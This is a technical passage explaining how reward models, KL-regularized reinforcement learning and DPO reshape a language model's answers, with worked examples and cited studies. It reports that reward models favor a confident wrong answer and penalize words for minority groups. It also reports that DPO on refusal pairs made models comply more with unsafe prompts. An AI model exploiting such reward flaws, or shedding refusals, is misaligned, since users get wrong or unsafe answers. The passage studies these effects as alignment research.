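Accuracy can mean agreement with people or agreement with the facts. A reward model that always predicts C over B agrees with 62% of raters, the highest rate any fixed prediction can reach, but gets the railway question wrong. Malik and colleagues mostly tested for correctness. On most of their benchmark's 1,865 prompts, a reward model must score one acceptable answer above three unacceptable ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. The table shows mid-2025 results for the conventional reward model with the highest average,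 Skywork-Reward-V2, and for two AI judges.

| Domain | Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | LMUnit, 72B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 84.6 | 87.2 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 54.4 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 72.7 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 91.3 | 88.1 |
| Staying on topic | 98.4 | 96.8 | 80.5 |
| Several correct answers | 81.2 | 90.1 | 81.1 |
| Average | 84.1 | 82.1 | 79.5 |

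The conventional reward model was best at recognizing answers that are safe or on topic, and worst at checking exact constraints, such as avoiding the letter "u". Factual accuracy is the domain closest to the choice between B and C, and even LMUnit picked a wrong answer there about one time in eight. Two language models labeled the answers in that domain and people spot-checked the labels, so errors that both models missed may remain.

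A reward model's benchmark score is a better guide to how well it picks among sampled answers than to how well it works in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 sampled answers, and benchmark scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the picks. The relationship was much weaker in reinforcement learning. Reward models with scores anywhere between 49.8 and 68.5 led to similar results, and some of the highest-scoring ones helped little because they came from a different lineage than the model being trained. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training.

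Newer AI judges do better on some tasks. *OSReward* (2026) tests whether they can tell if an agent has completed a task on a computer. Claude Opus 4.8 was right 89.7% of the time, just under the roughly 90% that the paper describes as a common working requirement for training, and the weakest judges scored about twenty points lower. Judging individual tastes remains harder. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether models can pick the answer that suits a particular user, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, did not exceed 76% in any domain.

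*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the source of such disagreements. It gave 21 AI judges about 50,000 pairs of answers from 17 datasets, and on average the judges agreed with the datasets' labels 66.48% of the time. It also asked each judge separately which answer had more of each of 87 qualities, such as clarity or detail. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of these narrower questions. This figure excludes two judges that strongly favored one position, and any judgment that changed when the answers swapped places. Seven human raters showed a similar pattern on 21 difficult cases, agreeing on the winner 57.6% of the time and on individual qualities 92.8% of the time.

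Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about which qualities matter most. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's answers about the qualities and fitted new weights for each dataset, which raised average agreement with the labels to 71.97%. Each dataset needed its own weights because, for example, longer answers tended to win in one and lose in another. A single reward score must use one set of weights for everyone. Different priorities explain only part of the disagreement, because judges often differed about the facts too. When they chose different winners, their agreement on factual accuracy was just 64.2%.

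### Scoring every one-token answer

Benchmarks test reward models on selected answers. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) instead had ten public reward models score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were about 128,000 or 256,000 such answers, depending on the model. Nearly all the models came from the top twenty on an earlier benchmark.

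The rankings differed considerably between reward models. Of two from the same developer, the one built on Google's Gemma ranked "LOVE" first and the one built on Meta's Llama ranked "freedom" first. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suggest that these words appear disproportionately in unsafe or rejected training answers, so the reward models learned to penalize the words themselves. The proxy would then depart from true value in another way, because the raters may have objected only to what those answers said about the groups.

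Common words also tended to score higher. A word's frequency in English predicted its reward in eight of the ten models for the "greatest thing" prompt, in all ten for "best thing" and in seven for "worst thing". This is partly because positive words are more common and also make better answers to a positive question. When the researchers controlled for how positive each word is, the effect remained in five models for "greatest", two for "best" and eight for "worst". The evidence for a general frequency bonus is therefore mixed, though the result for "worst" is hard to explain by positive words being more common alone.

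A reward model is supposed to add information about quality that corpus frequency lacks, so any bonus for common text would be a flaw. The bonus could come from raters, who may prefer conventional text, or from the language model on which developers built the reward model. Christian and colleagues suspect the language model. Either way, the bonus would add to the effect of the KL penalty in preference training, which already favors answers that are probable under the reference model.

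*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, supports the idea that a reward model inherits preferences from the language model it is built on. The paper compares words about achievement, such as "success", with words about relationships, such as "friends". In answer to positive questions, reward models built on Llama ranked the achievement words higher than those built on Gemma did, and ranked the relationship words lower. The probabilities that the underlying language models gave to these words differed in the same way, even in versions with no fine-tuning.

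To rule out differences in the preference data, the researchers trained small Llama and Gemma reward models on identical comparisons. In training on 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed, and stabilized about a third of the way through. With roughly 100,000 or more, it largely disappeared. But after the same amount of training, these models still differed from ones built on Qwen, a third model family. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models also still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. That team had used a method designed to preserve the original model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its preferences.

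## How reinforcement learning reweights the model's answers

Reinforcement learning uses the reward model's scores to change what the language model writes. If expected reward were the only goal, the ideal model would always give the highest-scoring answer, which for the railway question is C, the wrong answer. Developers usually include the KL penalty to discourage this.

### The objective and its solution

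For a prompt $x$, training tries to find the distribution $\pi$ that maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. Always giving C would earn a reward of 2.5, but C has a base probability of 0.05, so the divergence would be $\ln(1/0.05)$, or 3.00 nats. At β = 1 the objective would be −0.50. Leaving the model unchanged gives 0.025, so collapsing onto C is worse than doing nothing.

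Fan derives the best distribution with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which enforces the condition that the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to each answer's probability to zero gives

$$r(x,y) - \beta\left(\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + 1\right) - \lambda = 0.$$

Solving for the logarithm and exponentiating gives $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ times a factor that is the same for every answer. That factor must be whatever makes the probabilities sum to one, so

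$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}.$$

The reward-tilted distribution $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective, and because the objective is strictly concave, no other distribution does. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a second proof by rewriting the objective as $\beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, so the objective for any other distribution is lower than the maximum by $\beta$ times that distribution's KL divergence from $\pi^*$.

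### The railway answers at β = 1

For simplicity, the base model is also the reference model. The calculation multiplies each output's probability by the exponential of its reward, then divides the products by their sum, 2.482.

| Output | Base probability | exp(reward) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct and bare | 0.20 | 2.72 | 0.544 | 0.219 |
| B: correct and explained | 0.15 | 7.39 | 1.108 | 0.447 |
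| C: detailed, confident and wrong | 0.05 | 12.18 | 0.609 | 0.245 |
| D: more quiz questions | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.221 | 0.089 |

The new distribution is 0.73 nats from the old one. Expected reward rises from 0.03 to 1.64, and expected true value doubles from 0.31 to 0.62. Most of the gain in true value comes from moving probability from D to B, but the wrong answer also becomes almost five times as likely.

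Taking logarithms separates the two influences on each answer:

$$\ln \pi^*(y \mid x) = \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \ln Z(x).$$

With a base model as the reference, the first term is the logarithm of estimated corpus frequency and the second is the scaled proxy value. C has the highest reward but remains less likely than B because it started with a third of B's probability. Its reward advantage of 0.5 multiplies that ratio by 1.65, to 0.55. The factor of 1.65 is also the ratio of raters who prefer C to those who prefer B, 62 to 38. At β = 1, training multiplies the model's odds by the raters' odds. A smaller β gives the raters' preferences more weight, which makes C more likely and eventually lowers true value.

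Because of this multiplication, an answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, whatever its reward. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) also point out in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* that answers with equal rewards keep their original ratio. If an automatic check of the year replaced the reward model, A and B would earn the same reward, and A would remain a third more likely than B at any β.

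### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as an application of Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, the exponential of the scaled reward is the evidence, and the reward-tilted distribution is the posterior. Without the penalty, maximizing the reward would put all the probability on the highest-scoring answers, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. With the penalty, training updates the whole distribution instead of searching for the best answer, which preserves the model's fluency and range of answers.

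The Bayesian view also lets us separate errors in the target distribution from failures to reach it. C's probability of 0.245 is an error in the target, because the calculation above reaches the optimum exactly. Reducing that probability would therefore require a better reward, not a better training method.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little help in choosing settings such as β. It also doesn't explain why Bai and colleagues (2022) found that expected reward rises roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence throughout training. The formula does imply this pattern for small shifts, where the gain in reward is about $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{Var}(r)\,\mathrm{KL}}$ and $\mathrm{Var}(r)$ is the variance of the reward under the reference model. In the railway example, this approximation predicts a gain of 1.58, close to the actual 1.61. It doesn't explain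 why the pattern should last through a long training run.

### From whole answers to single tokens

Adding up the tilted probabilities of all the answers that share an opening gives the probability of the next token:

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \,\middle|\, x, y_{\le t}\right].$$

The expectation averages over the ways the reference model might finish the answer. Suppose A begins with "It", B and C begin with "The", and D begins with "When". "It" and "The" each have a base probability of 0.20. At β = 1, the exponential of the reward averages 2.72 after "It" and 8.59 after "The", so their new probabilities are 0.22 and 0.69. The word "The" receives no reward by itself, and its probability rises only because of the rewards for the answers that begin with it.

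Because the average is over exponentials, an opening with a small chance of a high reward can gain more probability than one with a higher average reward. Suppose one opening leads to a reward of 0 90% of the time and 5 the other 10%, while another always leads to a reward of 1. The first has a lower average reward, 0.5, but a higher average exponential, 15.7 against 2.7. If the two openings were equally likely before, the first is now 5.8 times as likely as the second. This makes sense because the tilt also applies to the later tokens, so the continuation with a reward of 5 now follows the first opening 94% of the time, up from 10%.

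Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found an opening word that made a base model's answers more often correct. They tested Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model answered correctly in 10.00% of its attempts, and in 13.23% when they forced it to begin with "Alright", although the word contributes nothing directly to a solution.

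The effect of later tokens also explains why sharpening a model's distribution over whole answers differs from lowering the sampling temperature, which sharpens each token's distribution separately. In *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, Tomihari and Sato (2026) consider the case where the reward is the model's own log-probability for the answer. The optimum is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1+1/\beta}$, which at β = 1 means squaring each answer's probability and rescaling. For example, if a model chooses between two equally likely tokens, one with a single possible continuation and the other with two equally likely ones, the three answers have probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Squaring these and rescaling gives the token with one continuation a probability of 2/3, while squaring the token probabilities and rescaling leaves both tokens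 at 1/2.

### What happens in a training step

Nobody can list every possible answer and apply the formula directly, so training works from samples. Schulman and colleagues introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO) in 2017, and Ouyang and colleagues used it for InstructGPT. In each step, the current model writes answers to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. The software subtracts β times the log-ratio between the current model and the reference model at each token. A separate value network predicts the score to expect from each point in an answer, and the difference between the outcome and this prediction is the token's advantage, $A_t$. Training then maximizes

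$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version of the model that wrote the answers. Tokens with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The clipping limits how far one batch can move the model. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, for example, raising a favored token from 0.30 to 0.36 improves the objective, but raising it further brings no extra benefit.

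Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), common in training with verifiable rewards, does not use the value network. It samples several answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers pass a check, those two get an advantage of 1.73 and the other six get −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect on the reward part of the update.

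The size of an answer's first update depends on how often the model writes it. In the simplest version of such an algorithm, the average change to an output's logit is proportional to its probability times the gap between its reward and the mean reward. For the railway question, this product is 0.20 for A, 0.30 for B, 0.12 for C and −0.62 for D. C has the highest reward but the smallest increase, because the model rarely writes it at first.

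### Why real runs only approximate the formula

Fan notes that PPO and GRPO optimize stand-ins for the objective. Sampling alone can make a run's outcome differ greatly from the formula. An answer with a probability of 0.001 appears in fewer than 1% of groups of eight samples, however high its reward. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, describe the resulting cycle, in which correct answers that are already common appear in more samples, receive more reinforcement and become even more common.

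The opening "Alright" suggests how strong this effect can be. If starting with it raises the success rate on a problem from 10.00% to 13.23%, the formula with a reward of 1 for success would multiply its probability by at most 1.32, however small β is. The base model began 16 attempts in 15.6 different ways on average, but Zhang and colleagues found that it consistently began with "Alright" after GRPO training. That is much more concentrated than the formula would suggest at those average success rates.

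The KL penalty adds further error because it is usually estimated from samples, since the exact divergence requires a sum over all possible answers. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares two common estimates. With $s = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ for a sampled token, K1 is $-\ln s$ and K3 is $s - 1 - \ln s$. Both are correct on average. For the earlier shift from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1, K1 is 0.59 for "yes" and −1.61 for "no", while K3 is 0.14 for "yes" and 2.39 for "no". Weighted by 0.9 and 0.1, both estimates average 0.37 nats. K3 is never negative and usually varies less between samples.

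An estimate of the KL divergence can be correct on average and still give the wrong gradient, because changing the model also changes which answers it samples. Of the four combinations that Shah and colleagues studied, only K1 subtracted from the reward gives the intended gradient on average. K1 added to the loss has an average gradient of zero, so it adds noise without keeping the model close to the reference model. GRPO usually adds K3 to the loss. For a single token, this gives the gradient of the KL divergence in the opposite order, with the reference model as $P$, and the exponential formula no longer describes the optimum under that penalty.

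When two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters were trained on mathematics, training was unstable with K1 in the loss and collapsed with K3 in the reward. The other two combinations were stable, and the one with the correct gradient produced models that did better on both mathematics and unrelated science questions. When the training data come from an older version of the model, as they do in many large systems, none of the four combinations gives an unbiased gradient.

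Some developers leave out the penalty. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, cite several recipes that set β to zero. As β approaches zero, the formula puts all probability on the highest-scoring answers, but real runs stop well before that point. Nicolicioiu and colleagues argue that the formula remains a reasonable model because training starts at the reference model and rarely runs to convergence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also observes that an explicit penalty often has much the same effect as stopping at a chosen KL divergence, and that PPO already limits the size of each step.

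### Picking the best of several samples

Best-of-n sampling produces a similar shift without any training. The reference model generates $n$ answers, and the one the reward model scores highest is returned. For the railway question, the procedure returns D only if all $n$ samples are D, which has probability $0.6^n$. It returns A or D only if no sample is B or C, which has probability $0.8^n$, and anything but C only if no sample is C, which has probability $0.95^n$. The probability of returning each answer is therefore $0.6^n$ for D, $0.8^n - 0.6^n$ for A, $0.95^n - 0.8^n$ for B, and $1 - 0.95^n$ for C.

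| Output | Reward-tilted, β = 1 | Best of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A: correct and bare | 0.219 | 0.250 |
| B: correct and explained | 0.447 | 0.446 |
| C: detailed, confident and wrong | 0.245 | 0.226 |
| D: more quiz questions | 0.089 | 0.078 |
| KL divergence from base (nats) | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The two distributions are nearly the same, though best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards and ignores the gaps between them. Its KL divergence from the reference model is at most

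$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Let $u$ be the fraction of the reference model's answers that have lower reward than a given answer. If there are no ties, selecting the best of $n$ multiplies that answer's probability by $nu^{n-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected answers gives the expression above. Ties can only lower the divergence.

The bound is 1.84 nats at $n = 16$, the number of samples in Malik and colleagues' test of reward models, and only 5.91 nats at $n = 1{,}000$. Best-of-n therefore stays fairly close to the reference model, but it needs $n$ answers for every reply. Tomihari and Sato list several projects that avoid this repeated sampling by training a model to imitate the selected answers.

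### Whether verifiable rewards add ability

The formula can only reweight answers that the reference model might already give. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the same limit, or whether it can add new abilities as well as make existing ones more reliable. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of solving a problem within $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$.

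*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared how models performed on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when the number of attempts, $k$, reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at $k = 128$. On the 2024 AIME, a base model also solved nearly all the problems that its trained version solved.

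Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. When the researchers read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest grade-school problems it had solved, they found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24. They had trained some models without a KL penalty, and adding a small one left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. By contrast, fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger model raised the whole pass@k curve.

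The curves can cross because training raises the success rate on some problems and lowers it on others. Suppose the rate rises from 0.1 to 0.9 on half the problems and falls from 0.02 to zero on the rest. Pass@1 then goes up from 6% to 45%, while pass@256 drops from nearly 100% to 50%.

Chen and colleagues argue that a lower overall pass@256 doesn't rule out new abilities. If one of eight sampled answers is correct, the estimated success rate of 1/8 implies a pass@256 of almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem cannot improve the measure, but it can narrow the model's answers. In their run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, continuing from the 5th to the 20th pass through the data raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed a larger number that the base model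 had solved. When the researchers trained only on problems with no correct answer among the eight samples, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

This is good evidence that the decline isn't inevitable, but weaker evidence of wholly new abilities. A model with a 0.001 chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails all 256 attempts 77% of the time, so the model may have had a small chance of solving many of the newly solvable problems from the start.

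"Sharpening" can also mean, more narrowly, favoring the answers to which the model already gives the highest probability, as in Tomihari and Sato's power distribution. This can be harmful when the most likely answer is a bad one. If each railway output is treated as a single string, squaring the base probabilities would raise D from 0.60 to 0.85. Mittal and colleagues used reinforcement learning to compare this kind of sharpening with training on a reward for correct answers. On the MATH-500 benchmark, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 66.9% with the correctness reward. With its own log-probability as the reward, it peaked at 63.5%, then fell to 19.6% by the end of training because short answers have higher log-probabilities and training came to favor them. On harder competition problems, a 4-billion-parameter model also did consistently better with the correctness reward, including at higher values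 of $k$.

Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on AIME. Sampling from a sharpened version of the base model gave no improvement over always choosing the most likely token, while reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from 10.00% to 19.32%. The two models' most likely tokens differed at about 4% of positions. Using the trained model's token at those positions and generating the rest with the base model recovered 90.5% of the gain. Within 256 attempts, this hybrid solved 67.5% of problems and the trained model solved 61.4%. The correctness reward supplies information that is missing from the base model's token probabilities, even though the base model can generate most of the solution.

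These experiments refute the narrow version of the sharpening claim but leave open the broader one, that training mostly selects among solutions the base model can already reach. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also defends the broader claim for training without outside exploration. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly attributes the gains in its study of arithmetic to changes in the model's output distribution rather than in its internal representations of errors.

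Whether training only reweights answers the model could already produce depends on how many attempts are allowed, since even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. If training raises a success rate from 0.001 to 0.5, it has only reweighted existing answers, but someone who asks once now has an even chance of getting a correct answer instead of almost none. In practice, the difficulty is finding the first correct answer to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) says this is why standard training stalls on the hardest problems, and proposes a curriculum to overcome it.

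The effect of reinforcement learning may also depend on the starting point. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning straight from a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32, whereas the usual sharpening appeared when supervised fine-tuning had already shown the model solutions to the same questions. But 32 attempts is at the low end of the range where Yue and colleagues saw base models catch up. Liu and colleagues (2025) provide stronger support for expansion. Tomihari and Sato cite them as showing that models given prolonged reinforcement learning can beat base models across a wide range of $k$.

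## How direct preference optimization moves probability

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on a fixed set of comparisons, using a loss much like the reward model's. PPO and GRPO instead generate and score new answers at every step. In theory, DPO leads to the same reward-tilted distribution as RLHF, but in practice it can move probability to answers that no rater compared.

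### Deriving the loss

The formula for the reward-tilted distribution gives the best model for a known reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used it in reverse, to find the reward for which a given model is the best one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x).$$

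Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between rewards, so the term $\beta \ln Z(x)$, which is the same for both answers, cancels. With $y_w$ for the answer that the rater chose, $y_l$ for the one the rater rejected, and the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, the reward model's loss becomes

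$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

The implicit reward of an answer is $\hat r = \beta \ln(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. It is positive if the answer is more likely than under the reference model, and negative if it is less likely. In the reward-tilted distribution for the railway question at β = 1, B has an implicit reward of ln(0.447/0.15), or 1.09, and C has ln(0.245/0.05), or 1.59. These are lower than their proxy rewards of 2.0 and 2.5 by $\ln Z$, which is 0.91. The gap between the two rewards is still 0.5, so the predicted share of raters who prefer C is still 62%.

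DPO removes the separate reward model but still learns from the raters' mistakes. Rafailov and colleagues prove that losing the constant affects neither the predicted choices nor the optimum. With unlimited comparisons and a model flexible enough to fit them, DPO would therefore reach the distribution calculated earlier, in which the wrong answer has a probability of 0.245.

The gradient for one comparison is

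$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)\,\big[\nabla \ln \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \ln \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

Training moves against the gradient, so the first term in the brackets pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up and the second pushes the rejected answer's down. As in reward model training, the factor $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$ is the predicted probability that the rater would prefer the rejected answer. It starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the chosen answer's implicit reward rises relative to the rejected answer's. Rafailov and colleagues found that a model could degenerate without this weighting. The β in front scales the whole step, while the β inside the implicit rewards controls how quickly the weight shrinks.

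Each training step requires only the log-probabilities of two existing answers. The reference model's values never change, so *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) computes them once before training and keeps no second model in memory. In the original DPO tests, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and matched or improved on it in summarization and dialogue.

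### A loss that depends only on the margin

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, called the margin, so it can fall even when the chosen answer becomes less likely. Suppose a rater picks B over C, and β is 0.1. Before training, both log-ratios are zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. If training lowers the probability of B from 0.15 to 0.10 and that of C from 0.05 to 0.005, the log-ratios become −0.41 and −2.30, the margin is 1.90, and the loss falls to $\ln(1 + e^{-0.19})$, or 0.603.

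The combined probability of B and C has fallen by 0.095, and that probability has to go to answers outside the pair. The table compares three models that all have a loss of 0.603.

| Model | A | B | C | D | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| D gains 0.095 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.695 | 0.26 |
| A gains 0.095 | 0.295 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
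| B gains what C loses | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

In the first of these models, training on the rater's correct preference has made the answers worse. Although C is now ten times less likely, the weight in the gradient has only dropped from 0.50 to 0.45, so training still pushes the model in the same direction almost as strongly as before.

B can lose probability in this way because a real model uses the same parameters to produce every logit, so widening the margin between two answers also changes the logits of the others. If each output had its own adjustable logit, a training step would raise B's logit, lower C's by the same amount and leave the other two alone, making B more likely.

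### Why preferred answers lose probability

Several teams had noticed that preferred answers often become less likely during DPO. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect "likelihood displacement" and tested whether it occurs in the simplest case. They trained three models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on a single prompt asking whether the model agrees with a statement. The preferred and rejected answers were each one token long.

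The preferred token's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, and most of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as "yes". But when OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most. Razin and colleagues call displacement catastrophic when the probability moves to much worse answers, as it did with OLMo-1B.

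A language model represents the context as a hidden vector and each token as a vector called its unembedding. A token's logit is the inner product of the two. The gradient of the margin between the preferred and rejected tokens moves the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. If the two tokens are similar, most of what their unembeddings share cancels, and the remaining direction may favor other tokens.

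In an invented example, the tokens "No", "Never" and "Yes" have two-dimensional unembeddings of (2, 1), (3, 0) and (−2, 1). "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 1). Adding this difference to the hidden vector changes the logit of "No" by −1, "Never" by −3 and "Yes" by +3. The logit margin of "No" over "Never" grows by 2, as intended. But if the three tokens started with probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, the probability of "No" falls to 0.13 and that of "Yes" rises to 0.86.

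For longer answers, the hidden vectors along the way matter too. Let $H^+$ be the sum of the model's hidden vectors over the positions of the preferred answer, and $H^-$ the same sum for the rejected one. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, as

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2.$$

A higher CHES score means the model represents the two answers more similarly. The derivation treats hidden vectors as freely adjustable, which they aren't, but the score worked well in practice. The researchers ran DPO separately on groups of 512 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, at five levels of similarity. Preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in groups with low scores. An earlier proposed measure, the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other,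 did not predict displacement.

Razin and colleagues had two chat models each write two answers to a set of unsafe prompts, then used DPO to train each model to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so they used a separate reward model to choose the preferred one. After training, Gemma-2B-IT refused 54.8% of the training prompts, down from 80.5%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4%, down from 74.4%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out test prompts. Training a model to prefer one refusal to another resembles training it to prefer "No" to "Never", and here the probability moved to answers that complied with the unsafe prompts.

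Keeping only the 5% of comparisons with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, prevented the drop and made both models refuse more often. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusal rates fell again beyond that, so the filter has to discard most of the data. The experiment is an unusually hard case because so many pairs matched. DPO has improved general instruction-following in many models, and Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often benign in that setting. Displacement is riskier where few answers are acceptable, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four earlier papers in which DPO tended to worsen mathematics and reasoning.

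### Why the most likely token gains

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) offers a second explanation, based on the softmax function. When training pushes a token's probability down, the gradient lowers that token's logit and raises each other token's logit in proportion to its probability, so the most likely of the other tokens gets the largest increase. This is the supervised fine-tuning gradient with its sign reversed.

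Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and training lowers the log-probability of the last one. A gradient step of size 1 on the logits changes the probabilities to about 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. The first token gains 0.10, but the last token loses less than 0.01. The rest of the gain comes from the two middle tokens, which were not part of the training example.

At the position where two answers first differ, the upward push on the chosen token cancels this effect on the other tokens. After that, their contexts differ, so each later token of the rejected answer receives only the downward push. Ren and Sutherland call the result the squeezing effect. It is usually worse when the rejected answer was already unlikely. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), it therefore intensifies as DPO continues, which would explain why the chosen answer's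 probability eventually declines too.

To see where the probability went, Ren and Sutherland trained models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 comparisons. They tracked the chosen and rejected answers, paraphrases of both, and various other texts, none of which became more likely during DPO. But the total log-probability of the model's most likely tokens, one for each position in the chosen answer, rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Supervised fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the chosen answers themselves more slowly, from −130 to −90.

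A sequence of the most likely tokens isn't necessarily a good answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration of probability could be why some models repeat phrases. In the railway example, D is the base model's most likely output, so it would probably gain probability if DPO were run directly on the base model. Developers usually run supervised fine-tuning first, which makes outputs like D rare, so the probability would instead go to whatever is already most likely under the fine-tuned model. *SPS* (2026) shows that the same effect arises in reinforcement learning when training lowers the probability of unlikely answers.

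### Fixed comparisons and fresh samples

Reinforcement learning can correct such a shift. If D's probability rose from 0.60 to 0.695, D would make up about 70% of the next samples, earn the lowest reward and lose probability again. DPO on fixed comparisons never samples answers from the model, so it could not correct D's rise this way. The KL penalty in reinforcement learning also covers every answer the model might write, while β in the DPO loss acts only through the answers in the dataset.

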